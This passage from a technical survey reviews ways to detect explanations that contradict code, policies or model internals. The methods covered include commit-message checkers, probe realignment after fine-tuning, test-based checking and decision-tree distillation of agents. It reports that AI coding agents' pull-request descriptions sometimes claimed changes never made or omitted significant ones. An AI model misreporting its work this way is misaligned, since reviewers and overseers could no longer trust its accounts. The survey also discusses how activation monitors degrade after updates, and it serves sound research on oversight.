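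Nguyen and colleagues' detector reached an F1 of 90.89% on Panthaplackel and colleagues' dataset and 93.38% on CCIBench, the cleaned version of that dataset. CCISolver's detector scored 86.19% and 89.54%. Nguyen and colleagues' detector has 220 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and beat several fine-tuned language models about thirty times its size.

In just-in-time detection, pairing an old comment with new code is realistic, because a reviewer sees the same pair before accepting a change. But the share of inconsistent pairs is artificially high because Panthaplackel and colleagues discarded consistent cases until the two groups were equal, so precision would be lower in practice.

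A just-in-time detector also assumes that the old description was true. This is reasonable for a comment in a well-maintained project, but much less so for an AI-generated explanation that nobody has checked. If the original explanation was wrong, a detector that looks only for the effects of an edit would miss the error in every later version.

### Descriptions of the change itself

Developers and AI agents also describe their changes in commit messages, which a reviewer may rely on instead of reading the edit. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. In 2018, a commit described as a routine update added a dependency containing a hidden backdoor that stole Bitcoin keys. The backdoor went unnoticed for months.

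*CodeFuse-CommitEval* is a benchmark for detecting such messages. Its developers had language models insert one of seven kinds of error into each message from a set of real Apache commits, then checked both the altered and original messages. The table illustrates the seven kinds with a made-up commit. To stop stalled transfers, the commit adds a time limit and error logging to the function "upload" in the file "transfer.py" of a network module.

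| Planted error | Example of a false message |
|---|---|
| Function name | "Add time limit and error logging to download" |
| File name | "Add time limit and error logging in settings.py" |
| Component | "Add time limit and error logging to the billing module" |
| Operation | "Remove time limit and error logging from upload" |
| Purpose | "Add time limit and error logging to upload to save memory" |
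| Missing feature | "Add error logging to upload" |
| Added feature | "Add time limit, error logging and automatic retries to upload" |

Six open-weight language models detected 85.95% of the false messages on average, with a precision of 80.28%. But they accepted only 63.8% of the true messages and wrongly flagged the rest. If one message in ten were false, only about one flag in five would be correct. The planted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones, as they were for DCIChecker.

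The models were best at catching messages that gave the wrong component, file path or operation, which they can often check by matching words in the message against the edit. They were worst at catching wrong purposes, and used far more tokens on them. An edit shows what the developer changed but often not why, so a detector may have no evidence against a false purpose. Telling the models to reason step by step made them flag fewer true messages but also miss more false ones. Showing them 20 more lines of the surrounding code helped the larger models but hurt the smaller ones.

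Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for natural errors in 23,247 pull requests by five AI coding agents. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3·s_s + 0.4·s_f + 0.3·s_t

Here s_s measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed, s_f whether the agent changed the kinds of files that the description mentions, and s_t whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. Descriptions that scored below 0.61 counted as inconsistent. There were 406 pull requests with such descriptions, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

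The 1.7% is a poor estimate of how often agents misdescribe their work, because the score doesn't measure whether the code does what the description claims. A description of a fix that doesn't work would still score high if it was a suitable length and the agent had changed the right kind of file. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labeled by hand, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, which implies that it flagged 23 of about 42 clearly inconsistent descriptions. The researchers chose the 0.61 threshold using labeled pull requests and drew the 600 from across the range of scores, so recall on an ordinary mix of pull requests could well be lower. They acknowledge that the score may miss subtle mismatches and penalize short but accurate descriptions.

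Gong and colleagues classified by hand 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly inconsistent. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had never made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Overclaiming was also the most common fault in the tool descriptions that Shi and colleagues studied. It should be one of the easier faults to catch here, because a detector can look for an edit that matches each claimed change.

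Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The accepted requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge if they were flagged, compared with 16.0 hours if they weren't. The association held when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the task and the size of the change, and they suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in the agents. But some flagged pull requests may have been rejected because the agent announced a plan and never carried it out, which would also make the description false. The researchers advise reviewers to check that the edit isn't empty and to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

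### When a model is retrained

All the detectors above depend on an edit that a person or a language model can read. Retraining a neural network also produces an exact record of what changed, but that record is millions or billions of slightly different numbers. Nothing in it corresponds to a deleted word such as "array", so a detector can't use it to tell which explanations to recheck.

For a policy, the nearest substitute for a code diff is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and list those in which they act differently. For example, a rescue robot's explanation might be "clears rubble near victims". That explanation still holds if the retrained robot differs only in which unexplored room it enters first, but it is false if the robot now walks past rubble with a victim behind it. Unlike a code diff, the list can miss changes, because it covers only the recorded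 situations.

For a model's internals, the best evidence comes from *probes*, simple classifiers, usually linear, that predict a property from the model's activations. A probe amounts to a short explanation, such as that activations on one side of a boundary mean the user is asking for something harmful. If further training shifts the activations, this explanation can become false even though the probe hasn't changed.

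Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that this happens quickly. In his experiments on small models, probes fitted to a model fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the activations but in a different form. To recover it, Dingeto ran the same inputs through both versions of a model and used about 7,000 pairs of activations to fit an affine map, which multiplies the new activation by a matrix and adds a constant:

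h_old ≈ A·h_new + b

The old probe then takes the mapped activation as input. Fitting the map requires no labels, and using it restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so training had also stretched or skewed the activations.

Larger models show similar drift. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a request called for refusal or compliance. Duan then updated the models and measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

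The effect depended mostly on the type of update. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. The effect also varied by property. Across all updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57.1% of cases, compared with 7.9% for probes for refusal or compliance. An overseer could therefore recheck some explanations before others. Duan trained a predictor that ranks probes by risk before anyone tests them on the updated model.

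Duan realigned the activations without labels, much as Dingeto did, and this repaired all 111 of the stale probes tested. The standard was lenient, as a probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUC. But the probes for personal information, which had deteriorated most, returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

These repairs work because the property is still in the activations. Dingeto also describes a case where it mostly disappeared. He trained a small language model so that probes could easily read from its activations whether certain words had appeared in the text, then continued training without that requirement. This time he fitted new probes at each stage, so they couldn't be out of date. Their AUC still fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps, and to 0.80 by step 2,000, close to that of a model without the special training.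 Realigning a probe can't recover information that is no longer in the activations. Fitting a new probe therefore helps an overseer tell whether an explanation points to the wrong place in the activations or is no longer true of the model. Probes have the advantage that their labeled test examples make this check possible.

SAE features usually have only a prose label, and there is little evidence on whether these labels stay accurate after fine-tuning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of the model's features. If that is typical, an overseer might have to recheck only the labels for those features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also uses the original SAE to find the features that fine-tuning disrupts. The researchers argue that because the SAE stays fixed,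 any change in its output reflects a real change in the model.

A real change in the model doesn't show whether a feature's label is still accurate. Suppose a feature is labeled "security bypass". After fine-tuning, it might respond more strongly to the same passages, and the label would still fit. But if it began to respond to any mention of a password, the label would be too narrow. A feature could also keep the same average activation while responding to different passages, and a detector that measures only averages would miss the change.

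Another approach is to prevent the drift. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with a penalty for adding or removing SAE features. The fine-tuned model kept most of the original features but changed how much weight it gave them. The original SAE still explained at least three quarters of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations. This makes it more plausible that the old labels still apply, but doesn't show that they do.

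Labels may no longer apply after the SAE is retrained, even if the model hasn't changed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting point, and tests whether removing matching features has the same effect on a vision model's output. Whether features that pass this test also keep their labels is still an open question.

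Labels would be fairly simple to test directly after fine-tuning. Researchers could run the old and new models on the same text, pass both sets of activations through the same SAE, and retest the label of every feature that now responds to different passages. They should also retest a random sample of the other labels to estimate how many false ones the comparison misses. Like the affine map, this test requires keeping a copy of the old model.

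## Turning an explanation into tests and running them

A detector can also check an explanation by running the artifact, without reading its logic. It uses the explanation to predict what the artifact should do in a particular situation, then creates that situation and checks the prediction. If a comment says that a function returns the largest number in a list, the detector can run the function on 3, 9 and 4 and check that it returns 9. Programmers call this a *unit test*. A failed test is evidence that the explanation contradicts the artifact. The method needs only inputs and outputs, so it could work for a neural network as well as for code, but the detector first has to turn the explanation into correct tests.

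### From null values to whole comments

*@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) made this easier by looking only at comments about null, the value Java uses for a missing object. The tool searches for a negation such as "not" or "never" within three words of "null". If it finds one, it predicts that passing null will make the method stop with an error (an exception). Otherwise it predicts that the method will run normally. A modified version of Randoop, which generates random sequences of method calls, then tests the predictions.

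In one date-and-time library, a comment described a parameter as "the chronology to use, not null". The tool predicted that passing null would cause an exception, but the method accepted it, and the developers corrected the comment. The tool's interpretation could easily have been wrong, because "not null" can also mean that callers shouldn't pass null, without specifying what happens if they do.

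Across seven projects, the tool found 29 real inconsistencies and raised 39 false alarms. Randoop tested only 433 of the 2,479 predictions, because it chose methods and values at random. Developers had fixed five of the inconsistencies by the time of publication, four by changing the comment and one by changing the code.

*Translating code comments to procedure specifications* (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach beyond null values. Its tool, Jdoctor, translates Java comments into conditions that a computer can evaluate, with 92% precision and 83% recall. These conditions helped Randoop find more defects with fewer false alarms.

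*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) starts from the code instead of the comment. A test generator runs a method and records the result, and GPT-3.5 judges from the documentation whether that result is correct. In one example, a method that should extract the package name "line" from "line.separator" returns "ine". GPT-3.5 judges this result five times and its negation, that the method does *not* return "ine", another five times, answering "correct", "incorrect" or "undecidable" each time. A consistent model would reverse its answer for the negation, so METAMON combines the ten answers into a score between −1 and 1.

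On 9,482 pairs, half of them with results changed by a planted bug, METAMON had a precision of 72% and a recall of 48%. A stricter threshold raised precision to 93% but cut recall to 20%. Without the negated questions, a low score was no better than a guess. Most pairs scored exactly zero, because the model either couldn't decide or gave answers that canceled out. Like the detectors that compare text with code, METAMON still relies on a model's reading of the documentation. Of the 21 wrong results it accepted most confidently, it accepted 16 because of faulty reasoning, such as a mistake about whether a half is larger than a third.

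### Testing comments written by language models

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) applied the method to AI-generated explanations. They had three language models write comments for 180 Java methods and checked all 540 comments by hand. At least half of the comments by StarCoder, an open model, contained a demonstrably false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3.5's and about a fifth of GPT-4's. According to one comment, a method throws an exception if a parameter isn't positive, but the code returns "not a number".

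They then tried nine existing techniques on 141 of GPT-3.5's comments. These included Panthaplackel and colleagues' detector in its post hoc form, direct questions to GPT-3.5, and measures of how similar a comment is to the code or to the developer's own comment. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy (the smallest p-value was 0.156). With only 141 comments, the researchers could have missed a weak relationship, but one that weak wouldn't have made a useful detector.

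In their own technique, *document testing*, GPT-3.5 first extracts testable claims from the comment, in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]". It then writes three tests for each claim. It receives the method's name and parameters, and some information about how to set up a test, but not the method's code.

The method doesn't require every test to be right. Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. The tests carry information as long as p₁ is greater than p₂. If the tests are independent, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the comment is accurate after n_p passes and n_f failures:

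odds after = odds before × (p₁/p₂)^n_p × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^n_f

Suppose tests pass 80% of the time for accurate comments and 60% of the time for inaccurate ones. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a comment is accurate by 1.33, and each failure halves them. Taking logarithms and rescaling turns the formula into a score, n_p − w·n_f, where w, the weight of a failure relative to a pass, is about 2.4 in this example.

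In the experiment, the score worked best when w was above 10, which meant that passes mostly just broke ties. This makes sense because one false statement makes a comment inaccurate, even if every test of its other statements passes. Tests of the same claim also tend to pass or fail together, so three passes are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Accurate comments had a significantly higher pass rate (p = 0.002), and the score had an AUC of 0.67. Kang and colleagues could have used it to remove 46% of the inaccurate comments while keeping 72% of the accurate ones. But if a third of the comments were inaccurate, more than half of those removed would be accurate. The AUC and filtering figures also exclude comments that were wrong about a method's purpose or mentioned code that doesn't exist, because running the method can't show whether such claims are true.

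More recent studies give very different error rates for AI descriptions of code. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a person checked 114 requirements that a model had inferred from code and labeled as implemented, and found that seven (6.1%) were not. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) reports that models included invented information in their answers to 58.3% of questions about code on average, and the best model did so for 40%. A long answer has more room for errors than a single requirement, so these figures don't show whether models have improved since 2024.

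The poor results for detectors that only read code need updating. *ETF* (2024) presents a detector that finds each code element mentioned in a summary and checks the summary's description of it. It reached an F1 of 73% without running any code. Shi and colleagues' DCIChecker, which uses a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, also did well on real tools.

Later work supports the decision to hide the method's code from the model that writes the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave 11 models real Java methods that contained bugs. The models often treated the bug as intended and wrote tests that confirmed it. In one case, a method for comparing text wrongly treated "abc" as different from the same three letters stored in another type of object, and the model wrote a test requiring that result. Adding a description of the method's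 purpose didn't help much unless the researchers also removed the code. A detector for explanations faces the same risk, because a model that is shown what the artifact does may write tests for that behavior instead of the behavior described in the explanation.

### Checking the tests with new code

A failed test may be wrong itself. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, deal with this by writing the method again from its documentation and running the tests on both versions. Their detector works in four steps:

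1. A language model lists the behaviors that the documentation promises and writes a test for each. If the tests don't compile, the model gets three attempts to repair them, after which CASCADE gives up and reports nothing.
2. CASCADE runs the tests on the existing code. If they all pass, it stops and reports nothing.
3. If any test fails, the model writes new code for the method from the documentation, without seeing the existing code for that method.
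4. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new code.

CASCADE reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse. The model writes the tests and the new code separately, so if they agree, both are more likely to reflect the documentation.

The startsWithAny method in a widely used Java library checks whether a text starts with any of several strings. It is documented as ignoring the difference between capital and small letters, but it actually treats them as different. The comparison happens in another method several calls away, so a reader of startsWithAny can't see the error. GPT-4.1 mini usually missed it when asked directly. The table shows how CASCADE would interpret different tests of this method.

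| Old code | New code | Example test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | "hello" starts with "he": true | No sign of a problem |
| Fail | Fail | "hello world" starts with "he" or "world": false, because the model misread "any" as "all" | The test is probably wrong |
| Fail | Pass | "HELLO world" starts with "hell": true | The documentation contradicts the old code |
| Pass | Fail | "Hello" starts with "a": false, but the new code always returns true | The new code is probably wrong, so report nothing |

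A wrong test can also hide a real contradiction. Suppose the model misreads "any" as "all" but writes "Hello world" with a capital letter. The old code treats "H" and "h" as different, so it returns false and passes the wrong test. Correct new code returns true and fails it. CASCADE would then report nothing, even if other tests had exposed the error.

To evaluate CASCADE, Kiecker and colleagues reviewed 4,474 commits by hand, looking for those in which a developer had corrected a false statement in a method's documentation without changing the code. They found 71 such methods in projects that they could still run. This avoids the artificial pairs and noisy labels of earlier datasets. The 814 consistent pairs consist of the 71 corrected versions and 743 other methods from the same classes, which the researchers assumed to be documented correctly. These are the results for the 71 inconsistent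 pairs and their corrected versions:

| Condition for a report | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test fails on the old code | 41 | 27 | 60% | 59% |
| The same test also passes on the new code | 17 | 3 | 85% | 24% |
| Full rule | 15 | 2 | 88% | 21% |

Running the tests on new code removed 24 of the 27 false alarms, but also 24 of the 41 correct reports. CASCADE missed most of the other inconsistencies because its tests didn't compile or didn't cover the false claim.

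The 88% precision also depends on half of the pairs being inconsistent. CASCADE raised 31 false alarms across the 814 consistent pairs, so on the full dataset only 15 of its 46 reports were correct, a precision of 33%. Recall stayed at 21%. When the researchers sampled the consistent pairs so that one pair in ten was inconsistent, median precision was 39%. On the same samples, GPT-4.1 mini had a precision of 10–20% when asked directly, and C4RLLaMA, the fine-tuned detector, had 12–13%.

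The corrected versions also show whether a detector is responding to the error itself. CASCADE correctly flagged 15 methods and stopped flagging 13 of them once the documentation was right. DocChecker, an older trained classifier, still flagged at least 98% of the methods it had correctly flagged, so it must have been responding to something else.

Kiecker and colleagues also ran versions of CASCADE on current open-source projects in Java, C# and Rust, mostly with an older model. They reported 13 previously unknown inconsistencies, and developers have since fixed ten. In the nine projects for which they give figures, CASCADE flagged 74 of 7,756 methods. Thirty of the flags were correct, but 17 of those were too minor to report. Checking 74 flags to find 13 errors worth reporting is a reasonable use of a developer's time. But an overseer couldn't assume the unflagged methods were free of such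 errors, because CASCADE missed about four in five known inconsistencies.

One of the errors was in the code. A C# function for generating random numbers crashed when a test gave it a very high minimum, although the documentation said it would work across the full range. Another was an omission in the documentation of a Rust function, which says that the function sets a value but not that it returns the difference between the old and new values. The tests caught this misleading omission because they checked for the new value, which is what most such functions return.

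### Agreement in both directions

CASCADE passes a description unless it has strong evidence of an error. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) does the opposite and rejects anything it can't confirm. It checks three versions of the same information: the code, a prose description, and formal annotations, which are logical conditions that a program called a verifier can prove. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the annotations require that the list isn't empty, that the result is at least as large as every element, and that the result is one of the elements.

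Clover makes six checks. In the first, the verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. For the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds the code from the annotations, the code from the description, the annotations from the description, the description from the code, and the description from the annotations. Clover compares each rebuilt version with the original. It runs both versions of the code on five inputs, compares annotations with the verifier, and asks GPT-4 whether the two descriptions mean the same thing.

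The proof alone wouldn't catch a missing condition. If someone deleted the condition that the result must be in the list, the code would still satisfy the remaining annotations, but so would a function that returned the largest number plus one. GPT-4 might write such a function from the weaker annotations, and the five inputs would then reveal the difference.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook-level programs and four altered versions of each. Its verifier covers every possible input, whereas a test covers only one. Clover rejected all 240 altered versions and accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 when each check had ten attempts. Of the 60 versions in which only the description was wrong, rebuilding the annotations exposed 57 on the first attempt and rebuilding the code exposed 39. But these two checks also rejected 9 and 11 of the correct programs, mostly because GPT-4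 made syntax errors, so some of the altered versions may have failed for the same reason.

Clover's comparison of descriptions was weaker because GPT-4 often overlooked added or missing information unless the two descriptions directly contradicted each other. Clover also requires a description that determines exactly one output for every input. A function that finds the largest number can be described this way, but a one-sentence explanation of a policy almost never determines every action.

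Rebuilding code can still help find omissions. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, count a description as complete if a language model can use it, together with the rest of the file, to write code equivalent to the original. In their example, a four-line Python function has the comment "Soft breaks". The comment is true, but a model that relied on it wrote a function that behaved differently.

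Their tool, Documentary, has a model compare the rebuilt code with the original, list the differences and add the missing information to the description. It repeats this up to five times. By the end, the model could rebuild 53.4% of the functions well enough to pass the projects' tests. A model also predicted the functions' outputs more accurately with the new descriptions than with the developers' own.

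The result depends on the model as well as the description. A capable model may guess what a poor description leaves out, especially if it can see the rest of the file. A failed attempt could be due to either a contradiction or a missing detail. For an explanation of a policy, the rebuilt version would be most useful for finding differences from the original, which a person or another model could then sort into false claims, important omissions and details that don't matter.

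### Wrong tests, vague claims and untested cases

Tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, nearly all the tests of a correct comment failed because they tried to open a file that didn't exist. In another, the comment said only that a method was out of date and might disappear in a future version. The model added a claim that the method no longer had any effect, and the test of that claim failed.

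Running the tests on new code should catch the missing file, since the tests would fail there too. This check is less reliable against an invented claim, because the model may make the same mistake when it writes the code. Both false alarms in CASCADE's balanced test arose this way, when the documentation left something unspecified and the tests and the new code relied on the same wrong assumption. Using different models to write the tests and the code might help, but they may still make the same wrong assumption.

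A vague explanation may produce no tests at all. A model asked to test "acts to support the mission" would have to invent a more specific claim. CASCADE treats an explanation with no usable test like one that passes every test, which suits developers who want few false alarms. An overseer needs a separate verdict for untested explanations, like METAMON's "undecidable", and a list of the claims that no test covered.

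Passing every test doesn't prove that an explanation is true. If a detector draws 300 situations at random and the explanation holds in all of them, the overseer can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 1% of such situations. For n passing tests, the bound is about 3/n. This bound applies only to random samples from the situations that matter. Tests written by a language model concentrate on the cases that the explanation suggests, and an explanation is most likely to be wrong about the others.

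For code, a detector can sometimes search for a counterexample instead of choosing inputs in advance. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) describes a system that turns conditions in the documentation into assertions, which are statements that must hold whenever the program runs. After a person confirms the conditions, the tool CrossHair analyzes possible runs of the program for inputs that violate them. This covers far more cases than a handful of tests, but only within set limits, and it requires readable code.

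### What a policy needs instead of unit tests

To test an explanation of a policy, the detector needs a *simulator*, a program that reproduces the policy's surroundings and responds to its actions. It also needs a precise version of the explanation. "Clears rubble near victims" might become "WHEN the robot is next to rubble and a known victim is within two squares, THEN its next action is to clear the rubble". The two-square limit comes from the detector, not the explanation. If the robot clears rubble one square from a victim but not two, the explanation may be correct and the test may be too strict.

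The detector also has to create the situation. Some simulators can only start from the beginning, so the detector would have to wait until the robot happened to meet rubble beside a victim. A simulator that lets the detector place the robot, the rubble and the victim directly is much more useful. But the robot may never reach that arrangement on its own, in which case its behavior there would be weak evidence of how it normally works. A policy with memory also responds to what it observed earlier, so the detector has to supply a plausible history in which the robot has already found the victim. Mistakes in this setup would make true explanations fail, just as the missing file did.

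The detector could adapt CASCADE's second set of runs to learned policies. A language model could write a simple robot program from the explanation, and the detector could run that program through the same tests. If the program also failed a test, the test or the setup would probably be wrong. The program would have to act in situations that the explanation doesn't cover, so the detector should test only the behavior that the explanation describes.

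Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so the same situation can lead to different results. One violation is still enough to disprove a claim about what always or never happens. CASCADE could test the random-number function in this way, since the function should never crash, whatever number it produces. A claim about what usually happens needs a threshold for how often it must happen.

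Suppose that "usually clears rubble near victims" means at least 80% of the time, and the detector tests the robot in 20 independent situations. If it flags the explanation when the robot clears the rubble in 12 or fewer, it will wrongly flag a true explanation at most 3.2% of the time. It has an 87% chance of flagging the explanation if the robot clears rubble only half the time, but only a 23% chance if the robot does so 70% of the time. Detecting the smaller difference reliably takes more runs. The runs should also cover different situations, because 20 runs from one starting point show only how the policy behaves there.

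A threshold that is reasonable for one explanation can produce many false alarms when a detector checks a large number of them. With a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, the detector would flag about 32 of every 1,000 true explanations. It could reduce that number by repeating each failed test in new situations before reporting a contradiction, but it would then miss some explanations that are only slightly wrong.

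## Checking explanations of agents that act in an environment

A policy that controls a robot or plays a game affects what it observes next, because its actions change the environment. One run of the game or mission, from start to end, is an *episode*, and the record of observations and actions is a *trajectory*. Many explanations of such policies are about trajectories, because no single action can show whether a robot "explores every room before clearing rubble". A simulator can produce thousands of trajectories, but a detector still has to relate them to the explanation. It can compare the explanation with a readable imitation of the policy, or translate the explanation into a form that a program can check against the trajectories.

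### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

Zhang and colleagues used a readable imitation to explain their rescue agents. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the policy.
2. For the move that needs explaining, follow the tree from its root to the leaf that outputs the move. The tests along the way, such as whether a certain room contains rubble, form the *decision path*.
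3. Put the path into words with a template and give it to a language model, along with a description of the game, a note on how to read the path and some worked examples. The model then writes the explanation.

The first stage uses an algorithm called DAgger. If the tree learned only from the policy's own trajectories, one wrong move could take it into a situation that the policy never enters, where it would probably make more mistakes. DAgger therefore lets the tree act as well, finds out what the policy would have done in the situations the tree reached, adds those answers to the training data and trains the tree again. The aim is the tree π̂ with the lowest expected loss:

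π̂ = argmin E[L(s*, a*, π)]

Here s* is a situation, a* is the policy's action in it, and L penalizes a tree π for choosing a different action. An overseer needs access to the running policy for this. With only a set of recordings, they could still fit a tree, much as *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), the first version of the method, fits one to sampled runs. But they couldn't query the policy in new situations the tree reaches. The tree also needs structured inputs, such as room numbers, and can't work from camera images.

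### Two reasons for one step east

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, the engineer moves one room east. An engineer that clears rubble as soon as it finds any would make this move to get closer to rubble, while one that explores every room first would make it to reach an unexplored room. The explanation "It is going to clear rubble" fits the move in both cases, so a detector that looks only at this move can't tell whether the explanation is false.

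The detector has to check other states where the two explanations predict different actions. For example, if the engineer is in a room with rubble while other rooms are unexplored, an engineer that prioritizes rubble will clear it, while one that prioritizes exploring will move on. The decision path provides some of this information because the tree was fitted to the agent's behavior in many states. The exploring engineer's path tests only whether rooms have been explored, which suggests that the engineer is ignoring the rubble.

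Zhang and colleagues compared explanations based on the path with ones based on sampled state-action pairs and ones based on no behavior data. They used a version of Pacman, the rescue game, and BabyAI, a grid world where the agent must reach a red ball among other objects. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew their true strategies and goals and could easily grade the explanations. However, a tree can probably imitate such agents more easily than it can imitate most neural networks.

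When GPT-4o compared the explanations with a correct one, it usually ranked those based on the path first. One exception was Pacman, where GPT-4's explanations ranked as the most correct 40% of the time with no behavior data and 32% with the path. This may be because explanations written without data contained fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

For the rescue game, a person also graded GPT-4's explanations. The first two columns of results cover 20 ambiguous moves, like the step east, for each type of agent.

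| Behavior data given to GPT-4 | Strategy correct, clears rubble first | Strategy correct, explores first | Strategy correct, fixed route | Next move correct, fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| Sampled moves | 60% | 0% | 5% | 65% |
| None | 70% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed a rescue by default, so its explanations were right mainly when that assumption was true.

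*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports how often GPT-4's explanations in the rescue game contained hallucinations, meaning invented facts or faulty reasoning. The rate was 0–15% with the decision path, depending on the agent and the kind of move, and 12–60% with no behavior data. For agents on a fixed route, it was 5% with the path, 30% with no data and 57% with sampled moves, so GPT-4 sometimes hallucinated more with sampled moves than with no data. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 was more cautious without data, which led to fewer hallucinations but also to less accurate explanations and predictions.

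The 2025 paper repeats the 2023 accuracy figures for GPT-4, and the other models it tested (GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling) are just as old. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes when reading a list of moves, so these hallucination rates shouldn't be used to estimate theirs. The ambiguity would remain, though, because even a better model couldn't tell from a single step east why the engineer took it.

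### Why good predictions can come from false explanations

Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict each agent's next move from the explanation it had just written. They expected hallucinations to go with worse predictions, but found no significant correlation. The experiment was small and could have missed a weak correlation.

This is a problem for detectors that score an explanation by how well a reader can use it to predict behavior. For the fixed-route agents in the table, the explanations based on sampled moves almost never identified the strategy, but such a detector would have scored them higher than those based on the path because they led to better predictions.

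A false claim may have no effect on the predicted move. If a explanation is correct that the engineer is going south to clear rubble but wrong that there is a victim underneath, the prediction will still be right. A true explanation can also contain too little information. The decision path covers only the current move, so it rarely helps predict what the agent will do after reaching its goal. When agents that clear rubble first were one step from a goal, GPT-4 identified their strategy every time from the path but correctly predicted only 40% of their next moves, compared with 65% when it had no behavior data.

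In the study with 29 participants, the odds of predicting the next move correctly were about four times as high with a path-based explanation as with none, and 18 times as high as with a template that listed the tests on the path. A program filled in the template, so it contained no hallucinations by the language model, but it was presumably harder to understand. Hallucinations in an explanation made no significant difference to the participants' predictions.

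A detector should therefore check different kinds of claims in different ways. It can check a claim about the current situation, such as where the victims are, against the recorded state. It can test a claim about strategy in states where a rival strategy would lead to a different action. A reader's predictions of the agent's moves are still useful if the detector also measures how well the reader predicts without the explanation, since some moves are easy to guess.

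The 29 participants failed to spot errors, so an overseer can't rely on people to catch what the detector misses. In the 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues also found that 40 other participants' preferences were about the same whether or not an explanation contained a hallucination.

### The surrogate gap

If a detector compares an explanation with the tree instead of the policy, the tree's errors add to those of the explanation. Suppose that the tree chooses the policy's action in 90% of states, and the explanation predicts the tree's action in 95%. In the worst case, these errors occur in different states, so the explanation is guaranteed to match the policy in only 85%:

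1 − (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.85

In the best case, the explanation differs from the tree only where the tree is wrong, and it predicts the policy's real action there. It then matches the policy in 95% of states. The two percentages alone don't show where in this range the true figure lies. The 85% minimum holds only if both percentages were measured on the same mix of states, because a tree that matches the policy well on ordinary missions may match it much less well on unusual ones.

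The gap between the tree and the policy can also cause false alarms, because an explanation that contradicts the tree may still describe the policy correctly. A sensible detector would use the tree to find states worth testing, then run the policy in those states before reporting a contradiction.

### Turning an explanation into rules

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) build rules from the explanation itself. Their system records a trained policy as it acts and sorts each measurement into levels such as "low" and "high". It then groups the situations by the action the policy took, keeps the most frequent ones and describes them using a template. For a policy that adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas, the explanation lists the levels of interference, signal strength and other measurements at which the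 policy tilts them upward.

To check the explanation, the system turns each condition c for an action a into a rule with the weight

w = N_ca / N_c

where N_c is the number of recorded states that meet the condition and N_ca is the number of those in which the policy took the action. For each recorded state, the rules choose the action with the highest total weight. If no rule covers a state, the system uses the nearest condition. *Fidelity* is the share of states in which the rules choose the same action as the policy.

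Across four tasks, average fidelity was about 80% when each measurement had five or six levels. It was 92–94% for MountainCar, in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. With only two levels, it was 49% for LunarLander, a spacecraft landing game. But the researchers measured fidelity on the same recordings they used to generate the explanations, so fidelity would probably be lower on new recordings.

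Changing the thresholds that define words like "high" can raise an explanation's fidelity but make the words misleading. Terra and colleagues give the example of an expert who considers a signal "high" above 13 decibels. Moving the threshold to 10 might separate the policy's actions better, but the expert would then misunderstand the explanation, so the detector and the reader need to use the same definitions.

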